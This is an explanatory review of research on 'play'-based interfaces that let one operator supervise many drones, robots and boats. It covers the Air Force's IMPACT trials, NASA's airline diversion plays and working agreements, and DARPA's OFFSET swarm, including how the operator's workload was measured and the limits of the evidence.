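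## IMPACT: calling plays for a dozen air, ground and sea vehicles

Every vehicle in the Army's simulator was a fixed-wing drone, so choosing one for a play mostly depended on which was free and close by. The choice is harder for someone defending an air base with drones, ground robots and boats, some of them armed, because a boat can't inspect the ammunition store and the fastest aircraft may have the wrong camera for fog. IMPACT, a control station that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed with other military services, includes software that recommends vehicles for each play. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) reported in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that IMPACT let one operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively.

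### From the control stick to the play

Before IMPACT, Miller worked with Mark Draper, Gloria Calhoun and others on an interface called FLEX-IT (Flexible Levels of Execution-Interface Technologies). In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe how an operator could move between levels of control during a flight. At the lowest level, the operator flew the drone with a stick and throttle. At the highest, the operator called a play aloud and the software planned a series of tasks.

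The "noodle" was an option between calling a play and flying the drone by hand. It was a bendable line that extended from the nose of the drone's symbol on the map. The stick and throttle shaped the line instead of steering the aircraft, and the line became the drone's path for the near future. An operator who wanted a quick look behind a hangar could draw the detour and then return control to the automation.

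Drawing a path typically took less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun compared this with an estimate of how long the same paths would take to fly, and put the saving in the operator's attention at 90 percent. For example, an operator who spends one minute drawing a path that takes ten minutes to fly would save that much. The figure assumes that the operator would otherwise steer the whole way, so someone whose drone can already follow waypoints would save much less.

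Nineteen drone operators commented favorably on storyboards and a demonstration of FLEX-IT, including on switching between levels. Pilots and video gamers later used a version for controlling several drones in 90-minute sessions. They also thought it promising but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use. Both tests collected opinions about a prototype and did not measure whether people flew missions better with it.

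A separate experiment at the laboratory did test letting operators set the level of automation themselves. In some trials participants chose the level for an image-analysis task, and in others the software changed it according to their performance. When participants chose the level, they were slightly better at a second task, noticing changes, but took slightly longer to analyze the images. Ruff and Calhoun think delegating may keep people more alert while giving them more work. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones preferred to give consent first. An operator's choice of level may depend on temperament as well as on what the mission needs.

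### One play from call to finish

The IMPACT operator sits in front of four screens. The upper map shows the current situation, and the lower one, the "sandbox", is for planning, so unfinished plans don't clutter the live map. The side screens show help information and video from the vehicles. A separate sensor operator interprets the video, while the IMPACT operator assigns the vehicles and directs their movements.

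Suppose the operator wants an aircraft to watch a building. Partly following the example that Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, use to explain the system, the play runs like this:

1. **The call.** The operator chooses air surveillance and then the building, from a list or on the map. The icons show what each play covers: a plus sign for a single place, a line for a road and a square for an area.
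2. **The vehicle.** A software agent compares the available aircraft and recommends one, taking account of travel time, fuel use and conditions such as the weather.
3. **The route.** A route planner works out the quickest path that keeps out of no-fly zones.
4. **The review.** The route appears as a dashed line. The operator can accept the plan by clicking a check mark or open further options and change it.
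5. **The flight.** The line becomes solid, and monitoring software tracks the play. It alerts the operator if, for instance, the aircraft won't arrive on time.

The operator has to supply only the type of play and the place, whereas the mission leader in the Honeywell prototype had to make at least five selections. But that leader was planning a whole attack by several aircraft, which is a much bigger job than watching a building. A base under attack may need many such plays in an hour.

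The review matters because the operator may know something that hasn't been entered into the software. If fog has come in and nobody has entered the change in visibility, the agent may recommend an aircraft with an ordinary camera. The operator can enter the visibility and get a new plan, choose the aircraft directly, or specify the sensor type, target size or priority of the play. An operator who wants more control can build a play from scratch or, in the later version, move a vehicle manually with the keyboard and mouse.

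The operator can also choose what the software should optimize. The effect is easiest to see with an invented scoring rule in which the lowest cost wins:

```
cost = importance of time × minutes + importance of fuel × liters
```

Suppose drone A would reach the building in 2 minutes and burn 6 liters of fuel, while drone B would take 5 minutes and burn 2 liters. The agent recommends the drone with the lower score. If a minute matters three times as much as a liter, A scores 3 × 2 + 6 = 12 and B scores 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, so the agent recommends A. If minutes and liters matter equally, A scores 8 and B scores 7, so it recommends B. In Miller's terms, the operator has given the software a small policy that applies to one play.

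*Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) explains that IMPACT can also present several courses of action instead of one. By comparing them side by side, the operator can see how much extra fuel a faster arrival will use. The comparison protects less well against bad advice, which misled people in the battlefield experiment by Rovira and others even when they saw every option ranked.

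Operators can edit a play after it has started. In training, they called a surveillance play and, while it was running, told the aircraft to fly a figure eight. The aircraft keeps its assignment and the operator changes only the detail that was wrong, whereas RoboFlag operators had to abandon the play.

The monitoring software checks a play only against the plan's own limits, such as its arrival time, so people could still leave unseen through a back door.

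### Turning messages into tasks

An operator with 12 vehicles also has to keep track of why each one is where it is. In the base-defense scenario, most new work arrives as chat messages. *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) describes a Task Manager in which a software agent turns these messages into icons that lead the operator to the necessary actions.

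If a message reports an unidentified boat, for example, the Task Manager lists the steps on the base's checklist for such an event. A step may have a button that opens a suitable play for the operator to review. The operator can also see which steps are finished, which helps after an interruption. The software can handle some tasks under a working agreement, a rule set in advance about who does what.

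The agent will sometimes misread a message, so the original stays visible in the chat window for the operator to check. A message that produces no icon is more dangerous, because an operator who relies on the task list may never reread the chat.

The Task Manager got its most thorough review in a study of team structure, a subject that Elizabeth Frost and others also presented on at a NATO symposium in 2018. Twelve participants worked with a human teammate and 12 with an autonomous one, and each teammate had its own vehicles. According to Frost and colleagues, the 24 participants rated the tool's general look 4.38 out of 5, its ordering of tasks 4.46, the clarity of the next step 4.42 and the icons 4.04.

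They still wanted three changes. They had to open a separate window to find out how far a task had progressed, they couldn't easily tell which play belonged to which task, and they had to inspect the outline of each icon to see whose job it was. (A solid circle meant the operator's own task, a dotted one meant a teammate's, and dashes and dots meant both.)

The redesign puts a bar under each icon, divided into one section per subtask, and shades each section when people finish that subtask. Each task has its own color, which its plays share on every screen. Columns replace the coded circles, and the operator can hide or show the columns for teammates. Participants had disagreed about whether teammates' tasks should appear on the main list, but all wanted to be able to look those tasks up. As of 2022, the new version had not been tested.

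All three requests were about keeping track of plays after calling them. Whitlow and colleagues had feared in 2002 that this would be most of the work in directing uncrewed teams.

### Operators ignored touch and mostly ignored speech

The designers let operators call and edit plays by mouse, touchscreen or voice. They expected operators to switch between these methods, since clicking is awkward for some jobs and speech is hard to use in a noisy room, but operators used some methods much more than others.

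In the first experiment, seven drone pilots and security personnel from an Air Force base used 13 plays to direct six vehicles for 20 minutes. One participant ran out of time. Of the remaining six, only two called plays by voice, and both went back to the mouse to confirm the plan. One tried touch, but nobody completed a play correctly that way because the screen often failed to register a finger on the small icons. The speech software got about 22 percent of words wrong even in phrases it was built to recognize.

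Before the second experiment, the designers enlarged the touch targets slightly and expanded the speech vocabulary from 84 words to 322. The speech error rate stayed about the same, at 23 percent, or 34 percent counting phrases outside the system's grammar. Of the 388 plays that eight operators called, three were called by voice and none by touch. Two operators who called a play by voice forgot to confirm it and went on to other plays, so those voice calls took an average of 14 minutes to complete.

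Speech had worked better in an earlier flight demonstration with several drones, where it shortened reaction times by letting the operator skip a cumbersome series of menus. IMPACT's second version had a quicker menu, which probably removed most of that advantage. When the operator right-clicked a vehicle or a place on the map, a ring of icons showed only the plays that suited it, so the ring for a boat included no ground patrols. Seven of the eight operators used this ring, and it was the most common way to call a play. But three relied mainly on the ordinary play menu and two on the Task Manager, so it was somewhat useful to have more than one way to call the same play.

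Operators did use speech to ask IMPACT questions. If a commander asked how soon a vehicle could reach a gate, for example, the operator could ask IMPACT a similar question aloud and hear the answer. Operators got most of the information for their replies to commanders this way despite the recognition errors, probably because asking was less work than looking up each vehicle and repeating a misheard question took only a few seconds.

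### An hour with IMPACT and an hour without

The second experiment also compared IMPACT with a baseline, a modern multi-vehicle control station without the play interfaces or speech control. Its eight participants had military experience, mostly as drone pilots, and an average age of 44. They trained for a whole day. The next day, each person worked through four one-hour missions, a simpler one and a more complex one with each system. They had four aircraft, four ground vehicles and four boats, and IMPACT offered 25 plays.

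Operators performed better on several mission measures with IMPACT, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out plays, and found it easier to use. The drop in clicks was to be expected, as were the Army's faster attacks. The mission results are more useful evidence. The participants were also much closer to the intended users than the young gamers in the Army's study of shared drones were, but there were only eight of them.

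### Seventeen vehicles at Jervis Bay

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand built a joint version called Allied IMPACT. They tried it in November 2018 at an Australian naval base in Jervis Bay, during Autonomous Warrior, a demonstration of uncrewed systems for coastal operations. Alongside these scientific trials, the event included an industry exhibition and exercises by the Australian navy and army (SLDinfo, *Autonomous Warrior 2018*, 2019).

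*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system combined 22 components from 14 organizations. One component searched intelligence reports and simulations of enemy behavior for the areas where vehicles were most likely to detect a threat. Another used an animated human figure to brief the operator and explain recommended plans.

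The two sets of trials answered different questions:

| | Live trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 6 | 7 |
| At the controls | An experienced Allied IMPACT operator | Visiting military experts |
| Mission | Stopping smugglers, protecting a unit, or defending a base | One hour with 35 tasks, drawn from all three missions |
| Evidence | Comments and ratings from seven experts who watched | Performance measurements and ratings |

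One operator managed 17 vehicles with IMPACT, and this is now the main figure used to promote the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fights On* (2023) cites it in announcing JADPACT, a successor meant to give a commander any mix of manual and autonomous control. Only six of the vehicles were real, but that was still more than the Army had flown or driven in its demonstrations, and they included aircraft, boats and ground vehicles.

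On average, the experts completed more than 92 percent of the mission, which would leave fewer than three of the 35 tasks undone if every task counted equally. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a commander's question, and more than 95 percent of their answers were correct. Pongracic and colleagues call the workload acceptable, "with some shedding of lower value tasks". Dropping the least important work is sensible under pressure, but it also suggests that these operators had little capacity left for a harder mission.

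Six of the seven experts saw great value in the concept, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. All seven thought it could speed up responses. Their trust in it varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to the immaturity of the system or the experts' limited understanding of it. The trial reports include no comparison with another control station, so they can't confirm the experts' opinion about speed, as four people with ordinary equipment might have taken more or less than 100 seconds.

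### Plays, planner or displays

Even the experiment with a baseline can't show how much the plays themselves contributed. IMPACT replaced several orders with one, recommended a vehicle, and gave the operator new icons, menus and task lists. Any of these could have improved the results. Separating them would take at least three more versions of the station:

| Version to test | What it would isolate |
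|---|---|
| Plays, but the operator picks the vehicles and draws the routes | The benefit of giving one order instead of several |
| Separate orders, with recommended vehicles and routes | The benefit of the planner |
| Separate orders by hand, with IMPACT's icons and task list | The benefit of the displays |

In older experiments with RoboFlag, people reported less work with plays than with waypoints alone, even though the plays had no planner. This suggests that a stored behavior can help even if the software gives no advice about which vehicle should carry it out.

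Displays can also help without plays. Ruff and Calhoun describe an aid for switching between two drones' cameras. It showed a computer-generated view that pulled up from the first scene and descended into the next, instead of cutting straight to the second picture. People then made better decisions about where to point the second camera, although they waited several seconds longer to see through it. The aid worked best when they could look around from above before descending.

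The evidence on planners is more mixed. The laboratory ran several experiments in which people assigned new jobs to drones and then changed the drones' routes, the same two decisions that IMPACT's software makes within a play. In one, highly automated routing slowed people down because they spent time checking an imperfect aid. In later experiments that varied the automation of both decisions, people finished faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low, apparently because mixed levels made it harder to remember what the software was doing.

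A play normally automates both decisions, so it may avoid some of this confusion. The benefit could shrink when an operator edits the play, for example by choosing the vehicle and leaving the route to the software. IMPACT's designers wanted to encourage this kind of partial control.

In the same experiments, people using the more automated version became complacent and missed an error the software made after a run of correct routes. An IMPACT operator who has accepted 30 good routes could likewise accept a bad one, and the time taken to click the check mark would not reveal the mistake.

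## Airline cockpits: plays with agreed divisions of authority

An IMPACT operator approves each plan before a vehicle starts on it. NASA researchers adapted the playbook to airlines and let people decide in advance which steps need approval and which the software may take alone. A military operator calls plays throughout a mission. An airliner mostly follows its flight plan, so a pilot or dispatcher (the person who plans and monitors an airline's flights from the ground) calls a play when something goes wrong, such as a mechanical fault or a sick passenger.

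The work came out of a project on flying airliners with one pilot instead of two. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, reviews the project's six experiments. In the first, ten crews handled diversions both side by side and from separate stations. When apart, the pilots became unsure who was flying the aircraft or whether the other had already entered a new altitude, which a nod can settle in a shared cockpit. In the second, when a captain asked for help, the person on the ground concentrated on that flight and stopped rerouting the others.

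*Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* (Shively, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) describes how a lone pilot might handle a fuel leak on the way to Boston. The pilot asks the software to diagnose the leak and then to manage the fuel, and tells the dispatcher that the flight must divert. The dispatcher has other software plan the diversion and sends the plan to the cockpit. The pilot checks it, has the software clear it with air traffic control, and gives the order to execute it. A person starts almost every step because the researchers think a human must hold ultimate responsibility. A play can combine many of these requests into one.

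### A play for a diversion

For the fifth experiment, NASA built plays into a ground station from which one person followed up to 30 aircraft. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe 13 of the plays in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. Calling a play starts a planner that ranks possible airports by factors such as risk, fuel, distance and weather. It also opens a checklist, with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue.

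Each play gives the planner a different set of weights. "Medical Emergency" puts extra weight on arrival time and medical facilities. In one example the planner recommended Cheyenne, where a trauma center was three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma center was farther from the airport. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could move a slider and run the ranking again, or ask for a rating of an airport that wasn't on the list.

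NASA calls this negotiation, though the software only recalculates and doesn't argue for its first choice. The sliders also can't express everything a pilot might know. Shively, Lachter and colleagues point out in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that a pilot may have information about the hospitals near an airport that the software lacks. A pilot who has heard that Cheyenne's trauma center is full would do better to reject Cheyenne than to lower the weight on medical facilities, because changing the weight would affect every airport.

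### Working agreements

A checklist that always assigns the same tasks to the software is a simple working agreement. Shively and colleagues define a full working agreement as a package of goals, procedures and responsibilities that people specify beforehand and can put into effect quickly. They compare it to an airline's standard operating procedures, which let two pilots fly together an hour after they first meet.

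The division of responsibility can depend on conditions. Software might follow a route on its own authority until it detects a hazard, then ask a person whether to continue. An agreement can also limit how often the software interrupts people. For example, it could allow the software to propose a new route only when the saving exceeds a certain amount, rather than every time the wind shifts.

For a later version of the ground station, NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) lists four modes:

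- **Auto:** the software acts and informs the operator.
- **Veto:** the software presents solutions and carries one out unless the operator intervenes.
- **Select:** the software offers options and the operator picks one.
- **Manual:** the operator does the task.

Unlike in Miller's early prototypes, the mode can differ from one possible solution to the next. The software scores each solution on measures such as risk, delay and fuel, and compares the scores with limits the operator has set for each mode. It then sorts the solutions by mode, with the most automated first, and within each mode by the operator's main criterion. The operator can override the mode of any step in the play.

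### One sick passenger, two agreements

In an invented example, a passenger has a heart attack and the planner finds two airports. The operator's main criterion is the time until the passenger reaches a hospital. A cautious agreement puts every choice of airport in select mode. A permissive agreement allows auto mode for risk scores below 10 and veto mode for scores from 10 to 20.

| | Denver | Cheyenne |
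|---|---|---|
| Flight plus ambulance | 15 + 16 = 31 min | 18 + 6 = 24 min |
| Risk score | 8 | 15 |
| Mode under the cautious agreement | Select | Select |
| Mode under the permissive agreement | Auto | Veto |

Under the cautious agreement, both airports have the same mode, so the software sorts them by time and lists Cheyenne first. The dispatcher compares the two airports, perhaps calls the hospital, and sends the chosen route to the cockpit.

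Under the permissive agreement, Denver ranks first because the software may choose it without asking. The software sends the Denver route to the cockpit and informs the dispatcher, although Cheyenne would get the passenger to a hospital seven minutes sooner. The dispatcher meant only to save time on approvals, but giving the software more authority also changed the destination.

A second limit would fix this case. If auto mode also required a hospital within 25 minutes, and the strictest limit decided the mode, Denver would drop to veto mode. The software would then sort both airports by time and propose Cheyenne. This works only if someone has thought to add the limit before the passenger falls ill.

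The captain and the dispatcher share responsibility for a flight, and both must agree to a diversion. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station for Reduced Crew Operations* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes ground software that, in auto mode, can send new routes to aircraft by itself when this is "safe and appropriate", but does not turn the aircraft. A captain who receives such a route might reasonably assume that a dispatcher has checked it, so the interface should make clear when nobody has.

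### Testing explanations, options and negotiation

Brandt and colleagues tested the first version of the ground station with four dispatchers and two pilots. Each participant worked through two 50-minute sessions of about six diversions. In one session they had the electronic checklist, the sliders, and a table showing how each airport did on each factor. In the other they had a paper checklist and a ranked list. Participants called plays in both sessions, and both versions gave some reasons for the recommended airport, so the experiment tested the added features, not the plays themselves.

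| Average rating out of 9 | With the features | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the diversions they chose | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Recommended diversions were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Would rely on it for a hard, urgent task | 8.00 | 7.33 | .24 |

Only the difference in confidence was statistically significant. With six people and several questions, one such result could be due to chance, and people can be more confident without choosing better airports. All six preferred the version with the features. One participant said of the table that a dispatcher would not be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why".

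Shively (2017), in *Tech Activity Update*, adds that average workload ratings fell from 2.3 to 1.7, just short of significance. In the other session, one participant was so busy that they forgot to look at the paper checklist, which didn't happen with the electronic one. This is a more convincing benefit than the lower ratings, since a missed step can be serious in an emergency.

NASA also found that participants didn't always understand a play's goal. The checklist showed who did what, but an operator who doesn't know what a play is for will struggle to judge whether it fits the situation.

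In the sixth experiment, the researchers put the planner, alerts and plays on a tablet in a cockpit simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with these tools and three without. Battiste and colleagues found no difference in the pilots' ratings of awareness, workload or trust, although the pilots clearly preferred having the tools. According to Shively's description, pilots without the tools followed current practice, using a paper checklist and no planner. Any benefit was therefore more likely to show than in the test on the ground, where both groups had the planner. Twelve pilots are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

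### Flying alone with a playbook

Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa, in *Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations*, argue that removing the second pilot means redesigning the roles of everyone in the air and on the ground. One of their concerns is that a lone pilot has no colleague to notice if they become ill, which two pilots do for each other almost without thinking. A playbook can't cover this in the usual way, because a pilot who has passed out can't call a play. The software would need advance authority to check on the pilot and take over some tasks.

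In 2021 the same researchers tested a playbook for a lone pilot with an automated co-pilot. Twenty pilots could call and modify plays in a flight simulator, and the researchers asked how this compared with having a human co-pilot. Tokadlı and Dorneich summarize the results in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming*. The pilots found they had become supervisors. They were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible and did not think their workload would be much higher than in a two-pilot cockpit. They used the playbook's display to see what the automated co-pilot was doing and why.

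The pilots still preferred a human co-pilot. Some changed their views of the automated co-pilot after flying with it, but they wanted it to take more part in decisions, as a colleague would. A playbook is a good way to give orders to a subordinate, but pilots also expect a co-pilot to question their orders.

These are opinions about a prototype, so they can't show that one pilot with a playbook is as safe as two pilots. The pilots' willingness to hand over nearly everything is also a reason for caution, because doing so would leave them monitoring, a task at which people tend to become complacent.

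### Giving the machine more authority over time

NASA describes working agreements as "a path to full autonomy". As automation improves and people come to trust it, they can do less of a task without changing its structure. An airline could start with its diversion play in select mode, move to veto mode after a year, and later allow auto mode for low-risk cases, without the crew having to learn a new procedure each time. The airline could also go back a step if something went wrong.

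The operator's job would depend on the mode, even though the checklist steps would stay the same. In select mode, a dispatcher has to compare airports. In veto mode, the dispatcher has to find a fault before time runs out. In auto mode, the dispatcher has to notice a report and decide whether to reverse something already under way. Someone who is good at comparing airports may be bad at the other two jobs.

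Trust is also a poor measure of whether the software should be given more authority. Shively described a NASA study, then in progress, in which the planner was made to give a poor recommendation and later apologize, sometimes adding that the bug had been fixed. If an apology restores trust, trust can rise without any improvement in the software. Operators also begin with different preferences for automation. In *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, Shively and Sadler asked ten drone pilots how much automation they would want in various emergencies. Most wanted to keep the option of taking control, but two wanted full automation every time.

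A better basis would be a record of how often dispatchers in select mode reject the software's first choice, and whether they were right to. Auto mode would end that record, because dispatchers would no longer choose independently. An airline could continue it by keeping a random share of cases in select mode.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues also propose shifting individual steps of a play to the machine as trust grows. Their experiment shows why operators' ratings are a weak guide. Ten drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire, with and without an assistant that recommended plays. With the assistant, all ten acted when a battery ran down too fast and when visibility fell. Without it, only two acted on the battery and five on the visibility. Yet their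 ratings of trust and workload did not differ significantly, and they rated their awareness of the situation almost the same (27.3 out of 46 with the assistant and 27.4 without).

The researchers had scripted the assistant's warnings to fit each emergency, so the study shows that people will act on good advice but did not test whether they would reject bad advice.

An agreement made in advance, like a play, covers only the conditions its writers foresaw. If a strike has closed Cheyenne's trauma center and the software has no record of the closure, it will still give the airport a good score and will not prompt a person for help. Limits on risk and delay return control to a person only when the problem affects something the software measures.

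Airlines rely on standard operating procedures even though these can't cover everything either. But a pilot carrying out a procedure may notice that it no longer makes sense, while a dispatcher may not be looking if the software has already sent the route. Shively and colleagues suggest that operators could change the division of tasks with a button or dial. One setting should put the whole play into select mode, so that an operator who senses a problem can slow everything down before identifying it.

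### Mixed modes for a fleet of boats

A 2026 study by van Tuijn and colleagues is relevant to whether one mode should apply to a whole decision. They designed two interfaces for supervising uncrewed naval boats. In the first, the software proposed tasks and a person chose among them. In the second, the person set goals and the software chose and carried out the tasks, which the person could stop only after they had begun. Two naval experts tried both interfaces in a scenario that grew more urgent, and neither was clearly better throughout.

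The researchers then combined them. In the mixed design, the software gathers and interprets sensor data by itself, but the operator can view the unfiltered data. The software also ranks possible actions and shows the reasons for its ranking. It performs routine maneuvers automatically, such as keeping the boats clear of each other, but waits for the operator before taking safety-critical actions. Two other experts evaluated this version and preferred different levels of automation at different stages.

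This supports NASA's decision to set modes step by step, but only weakly, because just four experts took part and the ones who judged the mixed design were not the ones who had tried the first two. In the Air Force's routing experiments, people worked faster when two linked decisions had similar levels of automation. Van Tuijn and colleagues themselves list confusion about who is in control as a drawback of mixing levels.

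To reduce this confusion, van Tuijn and colleagues' design lets people choose the modes before the mission and lock critical tasks so that nobody can make them automatic partway through. An airline could do the same with steps it never wants to leave to software. But the design's "human-approved" mode also lets the software act when a visible countdown runs out. An operator busy with another boat might never see the countdown, and the action would still count as approved.

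## Field trials: a hundred-robot swarm and fighter pilots' drone wingmen

IMPACT's operators directed at most 17 vehicles, only six of them real. Two later American efforts had operators command real machines under harder conditions. In one, a single person commanded a swarm of drones and ground robots around a mock town. In the other, which is still under way, fighter pilots direct drones from the cockpit. The swarm's designers published detailed data on the operator's workload, but the public evidence on the fighter pilots comes mostly from short official announcements.

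### Tactics as small plays

DARPA's OFFSET program (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) aimed to give small infantry units up to 250 robots for scouting in cities. One of its two teams was CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), led by Raytheon BBN. SIFT, the company behind Playbook, built CCAST's control interface, and Christopher Miller co-wrote the paper about it. The other team, from Northrop Grumman, was also "inspired by playbook frameworks", according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

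CCAST's operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles moving through a model of the town, seen from above. The real vehicles were out of sight. They searched for printed tags that stood for clues, civilians and hazards. Some hazards could disable a vehicle until a "medic" revived it.

The commander gave orders by calling tactics, which *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes as "a more narrow version of plays". One tactic sends five drones to inspect a building. Four of them look at its walls with cameras that point ahead, while the fifth films the roof from above. The commander could order this with two clicks, one to choose the building and one to send the request. Default settings covered details such as altitude. Software called the dispatcher then picked nearby drones that had the right cameras,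 enough battery and no other job.

A commander who wanted more control could change the defaults, name particular vehicles, or split the tactic into smaller steps and order each separately. The team had also planned for spoken orders but dropped them because speech recognition kept failing in the field, much as it had for IMPACT's operators.

### From tactics to a phased mission

A tactic usually covers one job in one place, whereas "Airfield Denial" in the Honeywell prototype covered a whole mission. The CCAST team built whole missions by arranging tactics in a plan before each run. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the planners considered the available vehicles, their equipment, the launch area and any earlier intelligence. The team tried to rehearse the plan in simulation. On the day of the run, the software matched the working vehicles to the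 roles in the plan.

Each tactic in a plan can start in one of three ways: at the beginning of the mission, after an earlier tactic ends, or when the commander sends a signal. A simplified plan, with invented building numbers, might look like this:

```
PHASE 1: gather information
  at start         ground robots patrol the main road
  signal WEST      drones inspect buildings 1, 2 and 3
  signal EAST      drones inspect buildings 4, 5 and 6
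  signal CENTER    drones inspect buildings 7 and 8

PHASE 2: locate the target
  signal SEARCH    drones take a closer look at building 7
  after SEARCH     ground robots explore inside building 7
```

In the headset, a signal appeared as a red button under a raised cover. Pressing the button released every tactic attached to the signal, so one action could launch dozens of drones. The planners gave each part of town its own signal because drones were more likely to collide if they all took off together. A third phase was typically for securing the target once the swarm had found it.

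The planners had decided what would happen in each phase, and the commander decided when to start each one. This division is useful because the right moment depends on things the planners can't know, such as whether everyone is clear of the launch area.

### Changing the mission during a run

Commanders couldn't rewrite a mission plan once it was running. One complained that there was "no real mechanism" for amending it when new intelligence or threats appeared. Commanders instead issued extra tactics alongside the plan. If the swarm found a clue about building 3, for instance, the commander could send more drones there.

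To redirect vehicles, the commander could stop their current tactic and give them a new one, or call them home. If a vehicle got stuck behind others, a "Nudge" tactic moved it a set distance so that it could look for another route. Julie Adams, who led the workload research, says in Uncrewed Systems' *Helping operators track bigger swarms* that a commander can select a play and "make minor adjustments to it". That is a fair description of a single tactic, but the larger plan was much more rigid.

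Missions tended to start with high-level orders and end with low-level ones. The plan's surveillance tactics ran out fairly early, and by then batteries, radios and motors had begun to fail. The dispatcher, which could not detect some of these faults, kept assigning broken vehicles to new jobs. A commander who had seen a drone fail to carry out its last two orders knew not to use it and picked the vehicles by hand. Some later tasks also needed precision, such as parking a ground robot within two feet of a tag.

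Manual control made up for brittle plays in RoboFlag, and here it made up for faulty machines as well. Walker and colleagues had designed the high-level controls first and added the detailed ones later, but they now think the opposite order would have been better.

The commanders issued an average of 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, compared with 33 in an earlier one. Walker and colleagues attribute the increase to faster menus and better mission plans. The faster menus probably helped, but a high number is an ambiguous sign, because a plan that fitted the mission well would leave the commander less to add.

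### How the researchers estimated workload

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They collected usable data from 12 shifts. Four took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because it was raining.

The researchers divided workload into five parts: cognitive, auditory, speech, physical and visual. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background sound. Neural networks turned these measurements into a score for each part. Nobody could measure visual workload, because an eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average from an earlier model. They then combined the scores:

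```
overall workload = 100 × (measured parts + stand-in values) / 70.4
```

The divisor, 70.4, is the highest total in the earlier model. A result of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. The stand-in value for visual workload can decide borderline cases. Suppose the measured parts add up to 30 and the stand-in value is 12. The result is 100 × 42 / 70.4, or 59.7, which counts as normal. If the true visual value were 14, the result would be 62.5, and the commander would count as overloaded.

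The system produced a new estimate every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range, or 3.1 percent. (The paper prints 3.2 percent, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) That comes to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Two-thirds of the shifts included at least some, and it was concentrated in a few difficult periods:

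| Period | Estimates | In overload |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 3.1% |
| Visitors' day, while guests were watching | 432 | 16.2% |
| Visitors' day, after most guests had left | 1,216 | 4.7% |
| Next day, with high winds and network failures | 1,250 | 6.1% |
| Final shift, shared by two commanders (one measured) | 1,046 | 0% |

### Why the commanders became overloaded

On the visitors' day, the team wanted to launch all 91 of its real vehicles immediately and keep as many as possible moving. Many blocked one another's paths. A commander would normally give the vehicles time to sort this out themselves, but with an audience watching, this commander issued new orders sooner. Workload rose with each burst of orders.

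Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for situations in which a swarm does better if its operator leaves it alone for a while. A new order can interrupt vehicles that are still settling into the last one, so a commander who anxiously sends orders too soon may create extra work for themselves and others.

The longest overload happened the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing, so the team restarted the system with just 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander struggled to get orders through. This overload lasted longer than the one with 91 real vehicles, so the number of robots is evidently a poor guide to how hard the job is.

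Both commanders mentioned the work of choosing vehicles individually. One said that without automatic selection they were "stuck in the mud" and couldn't think at a higher level. In some shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, because the dispatcher treated both kinds alike and launching a real one could endanger staff in the launch area.

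In Miller's terms, the commander needed a negative constraint, an instruction to use no real drones. The commander had no quick way to give that instruction, and so had to take back the whole decision instead of leaving the rest to the dispatcher.

### What "one human and 100 robots" means

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" The trials show that one trained person can launch and redirect a very large group of robots for hours, but several details make this result less impressive than it sounds.

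The thousands of estimates came from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system since 2017, so they provide very little evidence of how a newly trained soldier would cope. Even these two differed noticeably, with one accounting for most of the overload.

Many of the robots were also simulated. By the researchers' counts, neither commander, working alone, sent out 100 real vehicles in any shift with workload data. On the visitors' day, one commander used 103 different vehicles, but as many as 30 were simulated. The next day the same commander had more than 100 working at once, all simulated. Simulated vehicles couldn't block one another and always carried out their orders, which spared the commander some of the most tiring work. Two commanders shared the 110 vehicles used in the final shift.

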